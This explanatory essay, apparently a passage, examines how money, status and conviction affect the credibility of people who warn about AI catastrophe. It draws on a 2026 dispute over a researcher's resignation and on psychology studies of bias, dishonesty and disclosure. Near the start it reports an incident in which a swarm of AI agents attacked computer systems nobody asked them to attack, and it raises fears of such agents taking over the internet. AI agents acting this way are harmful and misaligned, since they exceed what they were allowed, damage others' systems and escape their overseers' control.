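# How Funding and Vested Interests Affect the Credibility of People Who Warn About AI

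## The speakers who warn about AI and what each stands to gain

Some researchers, executives and campaigners warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Their critics often ask who pays them, as jurors do with expert witnesses. The question is unusually hard to settle with AI because almost everyone who knows the subject well has money, a career or a long-held conviction at stake in how the public sees it.

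### What the speakers warn of

The most distinctive warning concerns loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In this review of the science, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, they judged from evidence up to December 2025 that AI systems could not yet pose this risk, though the systems were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. Others have since become more alarmed. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pointed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to an incident involving its rival OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to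 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Other warnings concern people who deliberately use AI to do harm, through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Even a system that obeys its user perfectly could help that user kill many people.

Specialists disagree widely about how likely any of this is. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of the 1,580 respondents in the 2024 round gave 10% or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.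 Three scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now spend much of their time warning about AI, while the third, Yann LeCun, says he is not worried.

The figures also measure different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so the result has little bearing on extinction. AI Impacts tells readers to treat its respondents' forecasts as rough estimates.

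A newcomer therefore cannot look up the right answer, and tends to fall back on judging the people who offer one.

### Why the question became prominent in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had over 115 million views a day later. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace of development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the call by that evening. Opponents responded by pointing to money and motive. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints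 AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that attacks on safety advocates jumped right after the resignation, and that accounts tied to the AI industry and the White House did much of the posting.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, so he is a participant in the dispute he describes. Suspicion also came from outside the right. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* raised the question for left-leaning readers.

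### Credibility, stake and discount

Source credibility is how far an audience is inclined to believe a statement because of who makes it, apart from what it says. Expertise, the speaker's perceived ability to know the truth on the matter, adds to credibility, while a vested interest, or stake, usually reduces it. A stake is something the speaker gains or loses depending on whether the audience believes the statement, whether money, status or progress for a cause. The discount is how much less an audience believes a statement because of that stake.

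A car dealer tells a customer that a used car has a sound engine. The dealer knows something about the engine, having looked under the bonnet, but also stands to gain if the customer believes the claim and buys the car. Suppose the customer would be 90% sure on the word of a mechanic who had inspected the engine and had nothing to sell, but is only 60% sure on the dealer's word. The customer has discounted the dealer's claim by 30 percentage points. If the customer was 50% sure beforehand, the dealer's word has still raised their confidence by 10 points. Concluding that the engine must be bad because a dealer praised it would go well beyond discounting.

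A speaker's personal stake is a reason to discount a claim when the listener does not share that stake. A car dealer, for example, earns a commission if the customer believes the engine is sound, whether or not it is. People who think AI might kill everybody have a personal interest in preventing that, but their audience has the same interest, so that interest is no reason to trust them less.

Money is the easiest stake to see, but it may not be the strongest. A campaigner who has spent ten years on an issue also has a stake in the cause, and gains a lot when the public comes to agree, even on an unchanged salary. Status is another stake, because people whom newspapers quote for their foresight would lose standing if their warnings proved unfounded.

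Critics of AI companies suspect that the companies' warnings about AI serve their own interests, much as a car dealer might warn a buyer off one car to sell them a more expensive one. They usually accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain, for example by shutting out competitors.

### The stakes, speaker by speaker

The table shows what would happen to each kind of speaker if the public and lawmakers came to believe the warning. "Safety organization" here means a nonprofit that researches or campaigns about severe risks from AI. The entries describe incentives and are not evidence of any particular person's motives.

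| Speaker | Money | Status | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organizations that philanthropists fund | Gain: more donations. Loss: donors who own AI shares may have less to give | Gain: access to press and lawmakers. Loss: attacks as "doomers" | Gain: the policies they exist to promote |
| Company leaders | Gain: the product looks powerful, and costly rules may keep out small rivals. Loss: slower releases, stricter oversight | Gain: a name for responsibility. Loss: blame for building the thing anyway | Gain: more caution across the industry. Loss: later arrival of the benefits they hope for |
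| Current employees | Gain: bigger budgets for safety teams. Loss: their shares may fall if development slows | Gain: respect from worried colleagues. Loss: trust of managers | Gain: safer practice where they work. Loss: delay to projects they believe in |
| Former employees | Gain: paid work in advocacy or safety research. Loss: value of any shares they kept, and future jobs in the industry | Gain: public attention. Loss: goodwill of old colleagues | Gain: support for the reason they left |
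| Investors | Gain: market leaders become safer bets. Loss: slower growth, and start-ups struggle with the rules | Gain: credit for foresight. Loss: blame for financing the danger | Either, depending on what they hope AI will do |
| Academics | Gain: grants for safety research. Loss: funding and industry work if the field slows | Gain: a public platform. Loss: the good name of their own life's work | Gain: attention to the risks they study. Loss: attention to other harms |
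| Opponents of regulation | Gain: donors give more when rules look likely. Loss: returns on AI investments | Loss: influence over policy | Loss: light regulation, and speed in the race with China |

Most rows contain entries on both sides, and for some speakers, such as the donors, it is hard to tell even whether the total is positive or negative. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, recounts an argument by the researcher Parker Thayer, who traced the accounts that first spread Coxon's post to funding networks around Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Both men fund AI safety and are investors in Anthropic, and Thayer took this as a sign of a public relations operation. But whether Anthropic shareholders gain when people believe the warning depends on the rules that follow. Licensing requirements that only rich companies can meet would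 probably help them. A general slowdown, or a ban on the most advanced systems of the kind Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would probably hurt them. Moskovitz and Tallinn's shareholdings alone therefore do not show which outcome they are paying for.

Company leaders who warn about AI also have mixed incentives. Alexander says cynics accuse them of advertising their product by calling it dangerous, distracting the public from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, or seeking regulatory capture, but thinks all of these explanations are false. Putting safety first can also cost a company money. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and delaying a share sale is expensive for a company that needs capital. Yet Berkowitz also suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only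 way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms, so a costly delay can still serve a company's interests.

Musk's remarks show how little a speaker's stake can explain on its own. Ough quotes Musk describing the alarm over Coxon's resignation as a "psy op" whose groundwork went back a long time. A day or two after that article appeared, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, writing "Dario is right". Musk's company competes with Anthropic but, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, also sells it a great deal of data center capacity. A suspicious reader could attribute the first remark to the rivalry and the second to the contract, so knowing Musk's interests doesn't help in deciding which remark to believe.

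Employees have less money at stake, though perhaps more relative to what they own. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. Public alarm would presumably bring more money to Hubinger's field and might slow Anthropic. Former employees can still have a financial stake too. Coxon told Axios that he quit before any of his Anthropic shares became his to keep, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also accuses of gambling with people's lives.

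Alexander relies on academics as neutral witnesses, but they are less independent than they appear. Alexander offers Hinton as an example of an expert with no tie to a big company, but Hinton worked at Google until resigning in 2023, so the description fits only the years since. Bengio has spoken of regretting his life's work, which seems an unlikely way to seek prestige, but he has also become chair of the international safety report. LeCun, who is not worried about AI, runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars.

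The nearest thing to a disinterested panel may be the respondents in the AI Impacts survey who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have hardly considered a question are unlikely to have built a career or a fortune on the answer, but they also know the least about it. Much of the difficulty with AI warnings is that the people with the most expertise tend to have the largest stakes.

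The opponents of regulation have the most one-sided row in the table. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group hostile to Sacks, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI holdings who steered federal policy to the industry's benefit. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reported that Sacks has given his blessing to a political operation of more than $100 million that aims to punish candidates who favor tougher rules. Sacks could still be right about China and regulatory capture, but an audience that discounts warnings because of who funds them has the same reason to discount the reassurances. Johnston makes this point against the critics, and concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism too.

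### Two questions in one

People who ask who pays for a warning are usually asking two questions at once. The first is whether, and by how much, audiences believe a speaker less when they learn the speaker has a stake, which psychologists can answer with experiments. The second is whether audiences should believe the speaker less. Experiments on audiences can't settle that, because it depends on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

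Readers can't allow for a financial stake they don't know about. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from the Midas Project's outlet, reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote pro-industry articles, some of them attacks on "AI doomers", and that most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship. Readers who took those posts for sincere opinion had good reason to be more skeptical. The safety side has undisclosed donors as well. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, a political group concerned with AI risk, for using a type of nonprofit that obscures where its money comes from.

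Audiences can also make the opposite mistake and discount claims that don't depend on the speaker's word. If a car dealer hands over the service history, the customer can call the garage that wrote it, and the dealer's commission no longer matters much. AI Impacts has faced the charge that it bends its survey to please funders. It replies, in part, that money for such work is easy to find, so it has little incentive to please anyone. Readers may fairly discount that assurance because it comes from an interested party. AI Impacts has also faced the charge that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey. It responds with the 5% median among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, a figure that a skeptic with the survey data could recompute without trusting AI Impacts' motives.

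## Suspecting bias and suspecting dishonesty

A listener who learns that a speaker has a stake in an issue can suspect bias, meaning that the speaker is sincere but sees the matter wrongly, or dishonesty, meaning that the speaker is saying something they do not believe. Laura Wallace, a psychologist who now teaches at Emory University's business school, illustrates bias with a grandmother who sincerely overrates her grandson. The grandmother may know the boy better than his teachers do, but a sensible admissions officer would not rely on her praise.

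A car dealer can mislead a customer through dishonesty or bias. A dealer who has seen a crack in the engine and says the engine is sound is lying. Another dealer, who needs the sale just as badly, hears a rattle, hopes it is nothing and tells the customer in good faith that the engine is fine. Both customers end up with a bad engine, but a perfect lie detector would catch only the first dealer.

People who attack AI warnings rarely say whether they are alleging bias or dishonesty, and a remark like "She's paid to say that" could mean either. When Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", and Musk called the alarm over it a "psy op", they were alleging dishonesty, because staging an event is deliberate. A critic who says that safety researchers spend too much time with people who agree with them is alleging bias.

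### How psychologists separated the two perceptions

According to *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026), persuasion researchers traditionally explained a source's credibility by its expertise and trustworthiness. The grandmother doesn't fit that scheme well. Someone who thinks she is honest but a poor judge of her own family might call her untrustworthy on the subject, and a researcher would then record a suspicion of lying that the person never had. The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken saw this problem early, and in the 1970s they distinguished "knowledge bias" from "reporting bias".

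In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) used two experiments to clarify the distinction between a speaker whose perception is skewed and a speaker who is dishonest. In three studies they then tested whether seeming biased does damage of its own. Someone who decides that a speaker is biased may also like the speaker less, think the speaker knows less and begin to suspect lies, and any of those could be what lowers belief. Wallace and colleagues therefore examined bias alongside untrustworthiness, lack of expertise and dislikability. Bias still reduced both credibility and persuasion, beyond any effect of the other three.

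A speaker who convinces an audience of their sincerity should therefore expect to regain only part of the credibility they lost. But the finding concerns how speakers seem, so a scientist wrongly thought to be biased would lose as much credibility as one who is.

In a manuscript under revision in 2025, Wallace and Emma Levine report that people punish false information less when it stems from biased beliefs than when it stems from dishonesty. A critic who wants to hurt a speaker's reputation therefore has a reason to allege lying even when the evidence points to bias.

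Suspecting a lie can also change whether people classify a statement as true or false. *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* describes two studies, one using six news reports about scientific findings and the other using 24 scenarios that stated the source's intentions. Participants always knew the facts, but the more they thought a source meant to deceive, the more likely they were to classify its claim as false. They were also more likely to accept a wrong number as true if the source had rounded it than if the source had given a precise figure that was wrong.

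The result applies only loosely to AI warnings, because they are forecasts and nobody yet knows whether they are true. But it suggests that some people who call a warning "false" after hearing who profits from it may be judging the speaker's motives, and may not have changed their estimate of the danger.

### When a speaker changes position

People expect a biased speaker to keep seeing things the same way, whereas a dishonest speaker might say anything. In a companion paper of 2020 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty studied "flip-flopping" and found that a change of position surprises people more when it comes from a biased source than from a dishonest one. In *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* (2020), they add that the two perceptions can also have different consequences for how persuasive the new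 message is. This may be because surprised listeners look for an explanation, and a natural one is that the biased speaker met evidence too strong to ignore, whereas a habitual liar who changes sides is more naturally suspected of having been offered something in return.

An audience would expect pioneers of deep learning such as Hinton and Bengio to think well of it, so their alarm about AI should carry more weight than the same words from someone who had always disliked the technology. But anyone who already thought that Musk says whatever suits him would have found his sudden support for Amodei unsurprising and learned little from it.

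*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025) gives this idea a mathematical form. In older models, each source has a fixed probability of giving false testimony, whatever it says. In the new model, a source can be biased in a particular direction. Participants in the paper's first study were more persuaded by testimony that conflicted with the source's bias. The older models cannot produce this result because they don't include the direction of a source's bias. The new model's predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in average belief across the study's conditions and were usually within 5 points of the observed averages on a 100-point scale.

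A small calculation shows why the direction of a bias matters. Suppose that half of all grandsons are brilliant, and that every grandmother of a brilliant boy calls him brilliant, as do 90% of the grandmothers of ordinary boys. Out of 200 grandmothers, 100 praise a brilliant boy, 90 praise an ordinary one and 10 admit that theirs is ordinary. A listener who hears praise should be about 53% confident that the boy is brilliant (100 out of 190), up from 50%. A listener who hears the admission can be certain that he is ordinary. If a careless teacher instead misjudges 30% of the boys of each kind, the listener should be 70% confident in whatever the teacher says.

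Liars can also consistently favor one side. A spokesman paid to deny a danger will deny it reliably, and his admitting it would be as surprising as the grandmother's admission. But a new employer would be enough to change what he says, while the grandmother would have to see the boy differently.

### A researcher who has believed in the danger since university

Imagine a safety researcher who read about the risk of losing control of AI at 19, joined a student group on the subject, wrote her dissertation on it and now earns a salary from a safety organization. A critic says she warns about AI because a rich donor pays her to.

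The charge of dishonesty is weak. She said the same things when nobody paid her, and she got the job because of her belief, so the money can hardly explain why she says them. But the same history that counts against dishonesty makes bias plausible. She formed her view young, her friends share it, and giving it up would mean admitting that she had spent her working life on a mistake.

Rules on conflicts of interest would mostly miss this. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* notes that every researcher has interests, "financial, personal, ideological, or otherwise", which may bias particular work, although financial interests get most of the attention. A form for declaring the researcher's funder would not cover the student group.

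Climate scientists have had the same worry about their own field. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* reports interviews with 47 of them, some of whom feared that campaigning for a policy would make their research look biased. One said that a scientist who becomes an activist can still do valid science but has "lost something in terms of the objectivity". Some worried most about their standing with other scientists, who are best able to judge their work. These concerns can all arise without anyone having faked a result.

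Bias can also enter a whole field without any individual reasoning badly. Suppose that 1,000 students hear the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 100 of them find it convincing. Of those 100, 20 go on to work in AI safety, and none of the other 900 do. A journalist who later surveys the safety researchers will find that they all think the danger is real, although nine in ten of the people who heard the argument rejected it. The researchers may still be right, since the 900 may have thought about the argument only briefly, but the researchers' agreement is very weak evidence that they are. The same selection presumably runs in the other direction at AI companies, because people who think the danger is small will be more willing to work there.

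The researcher's long commitment also counts in her favor, because it is how she came to know the subject. "Biased, but expert" (Wallace, Craig and Wegener, 2024) describes a similar trade-off for people who argue on behalf of a stigmatized group they belong to. Audiences see these advocates as more biased than outsiders who make the same case, but also as more expert. Whether the added expertise outweighs the added bias depends on the question. The researcher's expertise should count for a great deal when she describes how an AI system behaves in a test she ran. Her bias can affect her answer much more when the question is whether humanity will survive the century, because she has to rely on judgment where evidence is missing.

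Anything that limits the influence of her leaning would help. She could state in advance which test results would make her less worried. People who don't share her starting point could repeat her experiments, or she could design one with a skeptic. Mentioning the other side's arguments is less reliable. Wallace, Hinsenkamp, Wegener and Braun (2024) found that presenting both sides reduces concern about bias in some cases but not others.

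### A company leader accused of talking up the danger

If the head of an AI company warns that his next product could threaten humanity, critics may call the warning advertising, because a machine that could end the world must be very capable. Whether or not this is fair to the leaders who have actually been accused of hype, it is mainly an accusation of dishonesty. The critics are supposing that the leader privately thinks the product is much less dangerous than he says.

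The relevant evidence is therefore about what he privately believes. Investigators could compare his speeches with his emails, or with what he tells his board and insurers. They could check whether he voiced the same fear before he had anything to sell, and whether he acts on it, for example by delaying a profitable release, although he may also have commercial reasons for a delay. None of this would help much with the safety researcher, whose emails would presumably contain the same opinions as her papers.

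If the leader's emails match his speeches, he is sincere and his critics' main charge fails, but he may still be wrong. Someone who has spent ten years and several billion dollars building a machine may overrate it, much as the grandmother overrates the boy, and believing that it could end the world requires a very high opinion of its abilities. He could also be biased the other way, toward confidence that his own company will keep the danger under control. To correct for either bias, a listener needs tests by outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and no attachment to its product.

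### What giving up the money answers

Speakers under suspicion often respond by resigning, forfeiting shares or declining a fee. This can answer a charge of dishonesty because it removes a reason to lie. It is also a costly signal, since a person who did not believe the warning would be unlikely to make such a sacrifice in order to give it. If the company leader gave away all his shares and repeated his warning the next day, it would be hard to argue that he was trying to inflate the share price.

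Giving up shares would not fully answer even that charge, because a leader with no shares might still enjoy the attention. The sacrifice also has to match the suspected motive. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which is some evidence that he didn't resign to enrich himself through that company, but no evidence about his motives as an OpenAI shareholder.

Giving up money does not settle a suspicion of bias. If the safety researcher halved her salary, she would prove that she means what she says, which no careful critic had doubted. But she would still have the same reading, friends and years of work on the subject, all of which could bias her. The sacrifice might even deepen the suspicion, since people with unusually firm convictions are the most likely to make one. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ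 to return that October. Their neighbors could not reasonably have called them liars, but their prediction was wrong.

Money can bias people as well as make them lie, and giving it up might help a little more with bias than with lying. An executive whose fortune depends on AI being safe may sincerely come to believe that it is safe because the thought is comfortable. Selling the shares removes the pressure to believe this, but the belief remains, at least at first. The executive might need years, or an argument with somebody who never held shares, to notice that they no longer have a reason to want it to be true.

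## How much a known interest lowers belief

Psychologists usually measure how much a known interest lowers belief by showing two groups the same message, attributed to different sources, and comparing how much each group's opinion changes. Researchers have used this method since the early Cold War.

### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four short articles on whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw the same text attributed to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper.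 In a seemingly unrelated survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had called Pravda trustworthy.

Attendance was optional, and only 61 students came to all three sessions, so the main results rest on 244 readings. Hovland and Weiss calculated the share of readings after which a student had moved toward the article's conclusion, minus the share after which a student had moved away. This net change was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. For the article on submarines, it was 36% when the named source was Oppenheimer and zero when it was Pravda.

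The 16-point gap measures distrust in general, which need not come from a vested interest. *Pravda* had an obvious interest in what Americans believed about submarines. But the source on the future of cinemas was a gossip columnist, distrusted presumably for her lack of expertise, and she persuaded slightly more readers than *Fortune* did. The experiment also had no version without a named source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether the distrusted names had weakened the articles' effect or the trusted names had strengthened it.

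Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. The trusted sources had lost 10.7 points and the distrusted sources had gained 7.4, leaving them at about 12% and 14%. Hovland and two earlier colleagues had already seen something similar with army films and had called it the "sleeper effect".

A quiz on the articles' facts suggests why. Students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 81.5% and 84% of the questions correctly. But they didn't accept what the distrusted sources said, an attitude that Hovland and Weiss sum up as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". As the weeks pass, readers think of the argument without thinking of their reason for rejecting it. This can happen even if they haven't completely forgotten the source, although many students had. Among those who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source, the share who could name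 it fell from 93% to 55%.

Someone who dismisses an AI warning as a publicity stunt, or a reassurance because it came from a paid lobbyist, may therefore find it more plausible a month later. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that the issue reminds people of the speaker. A person who thinks of Anthropic whenever the dangers of AI come up would probably keep discounting its warnings.

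Later experiments found that the gap shrinks but does not usually close. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of results from 4,502 people, all from experiments that measured opinion at least twice. Right after the message, people who had read the credible source were more persuaded than those who had read the less credible one, by 0.42 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen reader of the credible source would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the other about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean that the source made no difference. About two weeks later the lead was 0.23, or roughly 56%. These averages exclude experiments in which the audience had not noticed the difference in credibility.

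### Correcting for a friend of the seller

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) studied a known interest more directly in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, by asking 121 students to price hypothetical used cars. For each car the students saw its blue book value (the standard price for its model, age and mileage), an estimate from somebody who had inspected and driven it, or both. The person giving the estimate could be anyone from an ordinary driver to an expert mechanic. The students also knew whether that person was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neither, and so which way the estimate was likely to lean.

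Their answers closely followed a weighted average. Leaving out a small term for the student's initial impression, it is:

judged value = (B + w × (E + b)) ÷ (1 + w)

Here B is the blue book value and E is the source's estimate. The bias correction, b, is the amount the student mentally adds to or subtracts from the estimate. The weight, w, is how much the estimate counts relative to the blue book value, which has a weight of 1.

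Suppose the blue book value is $550 and an expert mechanic, who is a friend of the seller, says $600. Students who were looking for a fair price treated $600 from a seller's friend as if it were $561, so b is −$39. The weight for this kind of expert was 2.77. The judged value is then (550 + 2.77 × 561) ÷ 3.77, or $558. Without the correction it would be $587, so the friendship lowers the judged value by $29.

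If the seller's friend is an ordinary driver, the weight drops to 0.84. The students still subtract $39 from the estimate, but this lowers their final price by only $18, from $573 to $555. The share of the correction that reaches the final price is w ÷ (1 + w), where w is the weight, which comes to 73% for the expert and 46% for the ordinary driver. Expertise amplifies the effect of bias because the students rely more on experts, not because they think experts are more biased.

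Birnbaum and Stegner had tested this model against two rivals. In one, people estimate a price first and then adjust for bias, so bias would have the same effect whether the source was an expert or a novice. In the other, people average in the bias as a separate item, so it would matter less when the source was an expert. Neither fitted, because the gap between the buyer's friend and the seller's friend widened with expertise in all five experiments.

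Experts also lost some influence when they were biased. An expert with no ties to either side had a weight of 4.33, compared with 2.77 for an equally skilled friend of the seller. The source's loyalty mattered less when students had other information. It shifted the fair price by about $77 on average when they had only the estimate, and by about $47 when they also had the blue book value.

The head of an AI company is in some ways like the expert mechanic who is a friend of the buyer or seller. People who know little about AI have to rely heavily on what such a person says, so any correction they make for bias will greatly affect what they believe. The students were told that the seller's friend would push the price up, but audiences for AI warnings lack that guidance, and an AI executive could either gain or lose from public alarm. Listeners who can't tell whether the bias b is positive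 or negative can still give the speaker less weight, but they don't know which way to adjust the claim.

Listeners' own interests can also affect how they weigh estimates. In the fifth experiment, 60 more students priced cars as an adviser to the buyer, as an adviser to the seller and as a neutral judge. Given two estimates, they gave extra weight to the lower one when advising the buyer and to the higher one when advising the seller. Even as neutral judges they leaned somewhat toward the lower estimate, perhaps because students mostly think of themselves as buyers. Similarly, an investor in AI and a parent worried about it could presumably hear the same two experts and weigh their estimates differently.

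### Accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest

Many people expect scientific claims to be judged on the evidence alone. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they are. Participants read claims such as one by a Dr. Martinez that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Half of the claims appeared alone, and the others came with a sentence that undermined either the research or the researcher, for example that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. Participants then rated the claim itself on a six-point scale.

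The first experiment had 439 college students. Barnes and colleagues repeated it with 199 adults from 39 US states, because psychology students are a narrow group, and found the same pattern. The table shows the average fall in support for the claim, in standard deviations.

| What participants learned | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist fabricated data for this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
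| The scientist fabricated data for an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The statistical tests found no reliable difference among the first four rows. A consulting fee, which is legal and common, lowered support by 0.59 points among the students and 0.83 among the adults on the six-point scale, about as much as proven fraud did. The tests could have missed a modest difference, so the effects may not be identical. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the person to do clearly less harm than attacks on the data, but the results did not show this.

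The last two rows are unexpected. Participants barely reacted when told that a scientist was sloppy, although that is arguably a better reason to doubt a result than a consulting fee. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people care more about a scientist's motives and integrity than about ability. Birnbaum and Stegner's students, by contrast, gave expert mechanics several times as much weight as ordinary drivers. The two results may be compatible, because most people still see a sloppy university scientist as an expert but don't see an ordinary driver as an expert on cars.

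Critics of a scientific claim could exploit this effect, and some appear to do so already. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in medicine. An accusation about money is quick to make, needs no knowledge of the subject, and can lower belief in true claims as well as false ones. But Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose invented or obscure claims so that nobody would have firm views about them. The effect could well be smaller in a familiar controversy.

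### Doctors and company-funded drug trials

Doctors have good reason to be wary of drug company research. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) notes that industry-funded trials report positive conclusions more often than other trials, and that internal documents released through lawsuits have shown companies selectively reporting favorable results.

Two experiments nevertheless found no sign that doctors react strongly when they learn who paid for a trial. In the 2014 paper's randomized trial, general practitioners read summaries with or without information about funding and conflicts of interest, and there was no evidence that this information had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) reports an experiment in which Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic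 to be equally reliable and relevant whether or not its summary disclosed industry funding. They were more critical when the result was positive. The paper notes that the psychiatrists' indifference to the disclosure did not match their attitudes to drug companies.

This may be because readers easily skip a line about funding, or are so used to such lines that they no longer notice them, whereas Barnes and colleagues put the accusation in its own sentence right after the claim. The Dutch study also found that psychiatrists considered the trial more credible if they received visits from company representatives or took company money, and less credible if they had more scientific experience. Some of the bias seems to have come from the psychiatrists themselves, as with the students advising the buyer.

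### What limits the discount

A source's credibility matters most to people who have no opinion on a subject and know little about it. In the experiments Kumkale and colleagues examined, the credible source's initial advantage among such people was 0.75 standard deviations. Among people who had no opinion but knew a good deal about the general area, it was 0.46. On subjects where people were likely to have an opinion already, such as gun control or abortion, it was 0.33 for those with little or moderate knowledge and 0.24 for the well informed.

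At Yale, students' prior agreement with an article affected their judgment of it about as much as its source did. Among students who already agreed with the article, 72% thought its conclusion justified when it came from a trusted source, such as Oppenheimer, and 51% when it came from a distrusted one, such as Pravda. Among those who disagreed or had no view, the figures were 50% and 37%.

A source's credibility also matters less when people pay attention to the arguments. In the experiments on new subjects, the credible source led by 0.78 when participants met the message once and by 0.53 when they met it repeatedly, which gave them more chance to think about what it said. The lead lasted better with repetition, whereas after a single exposure it had fallen to 0.27 by the later measurement. Messages with no named source lost hardly any of their effect over the same period, so opinions based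 on arguments seem to last better than opinions based on a name. However, these comparisons are between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

A person hearing about AI catastrophe for the first time is close to the 0.75 case and is likely to be swayed heavily by who is speaking. Someone who has followed the debate for years is closer to 0.24. An exposé about a safety organization's donors should therefore influence newcomers most, and they are probably its intended audience.

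Credentials may also fail to persuade because the audience has heard the speaker's position first. In *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?*, Andrews, Walter and Atad (2025) ran two experiments on scientific topics, one with an expert source (474 participants) and one with a nonexpert (411). They varied whether participants learned the source's qualifications before or after its position. The order could matter a lot on topics that touch people's values. Readers who learn that a woman is a computer science professor, and then that she favors a pause in AI development, have a reason to take the pause seriously, while those who learn her position first may decide she is a crank and then doubt her qualifications. Andrews and colleagues conclude that credibility is useful only under some conditions, and warn against equating it with persuasion.

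### Why disclosing an interest can backfire

Making speakers declare their conflicts of interest is the obvious remedy if people discount a speaker once they know about a stake. But it works only if the audience discounts by roughly the right amount. Experiments with foot powder can't show whether it does, because nobody knows how much a consulting fee distorts an imaginary scientist's work. An experiment in which the right answer is known can test this.

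In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants called estimators guessed how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who had better information about the jar, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more only if the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment the estimators learned about this conflict of interest, and in another they didn't.

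Estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who didn't, and their advisers earned more. Advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed, and estimators didn't correct enough to make up for it. As an invented example, suppose the jar holds $15. An adviser with a secret conflict says $18, and the estimator guesses $17. An adviser with a disclosed conflict says $23, and the estimator subtracts $4 and guesses $19. The second estimator discounts the advice more than the first but misses by $4 instead of $2.

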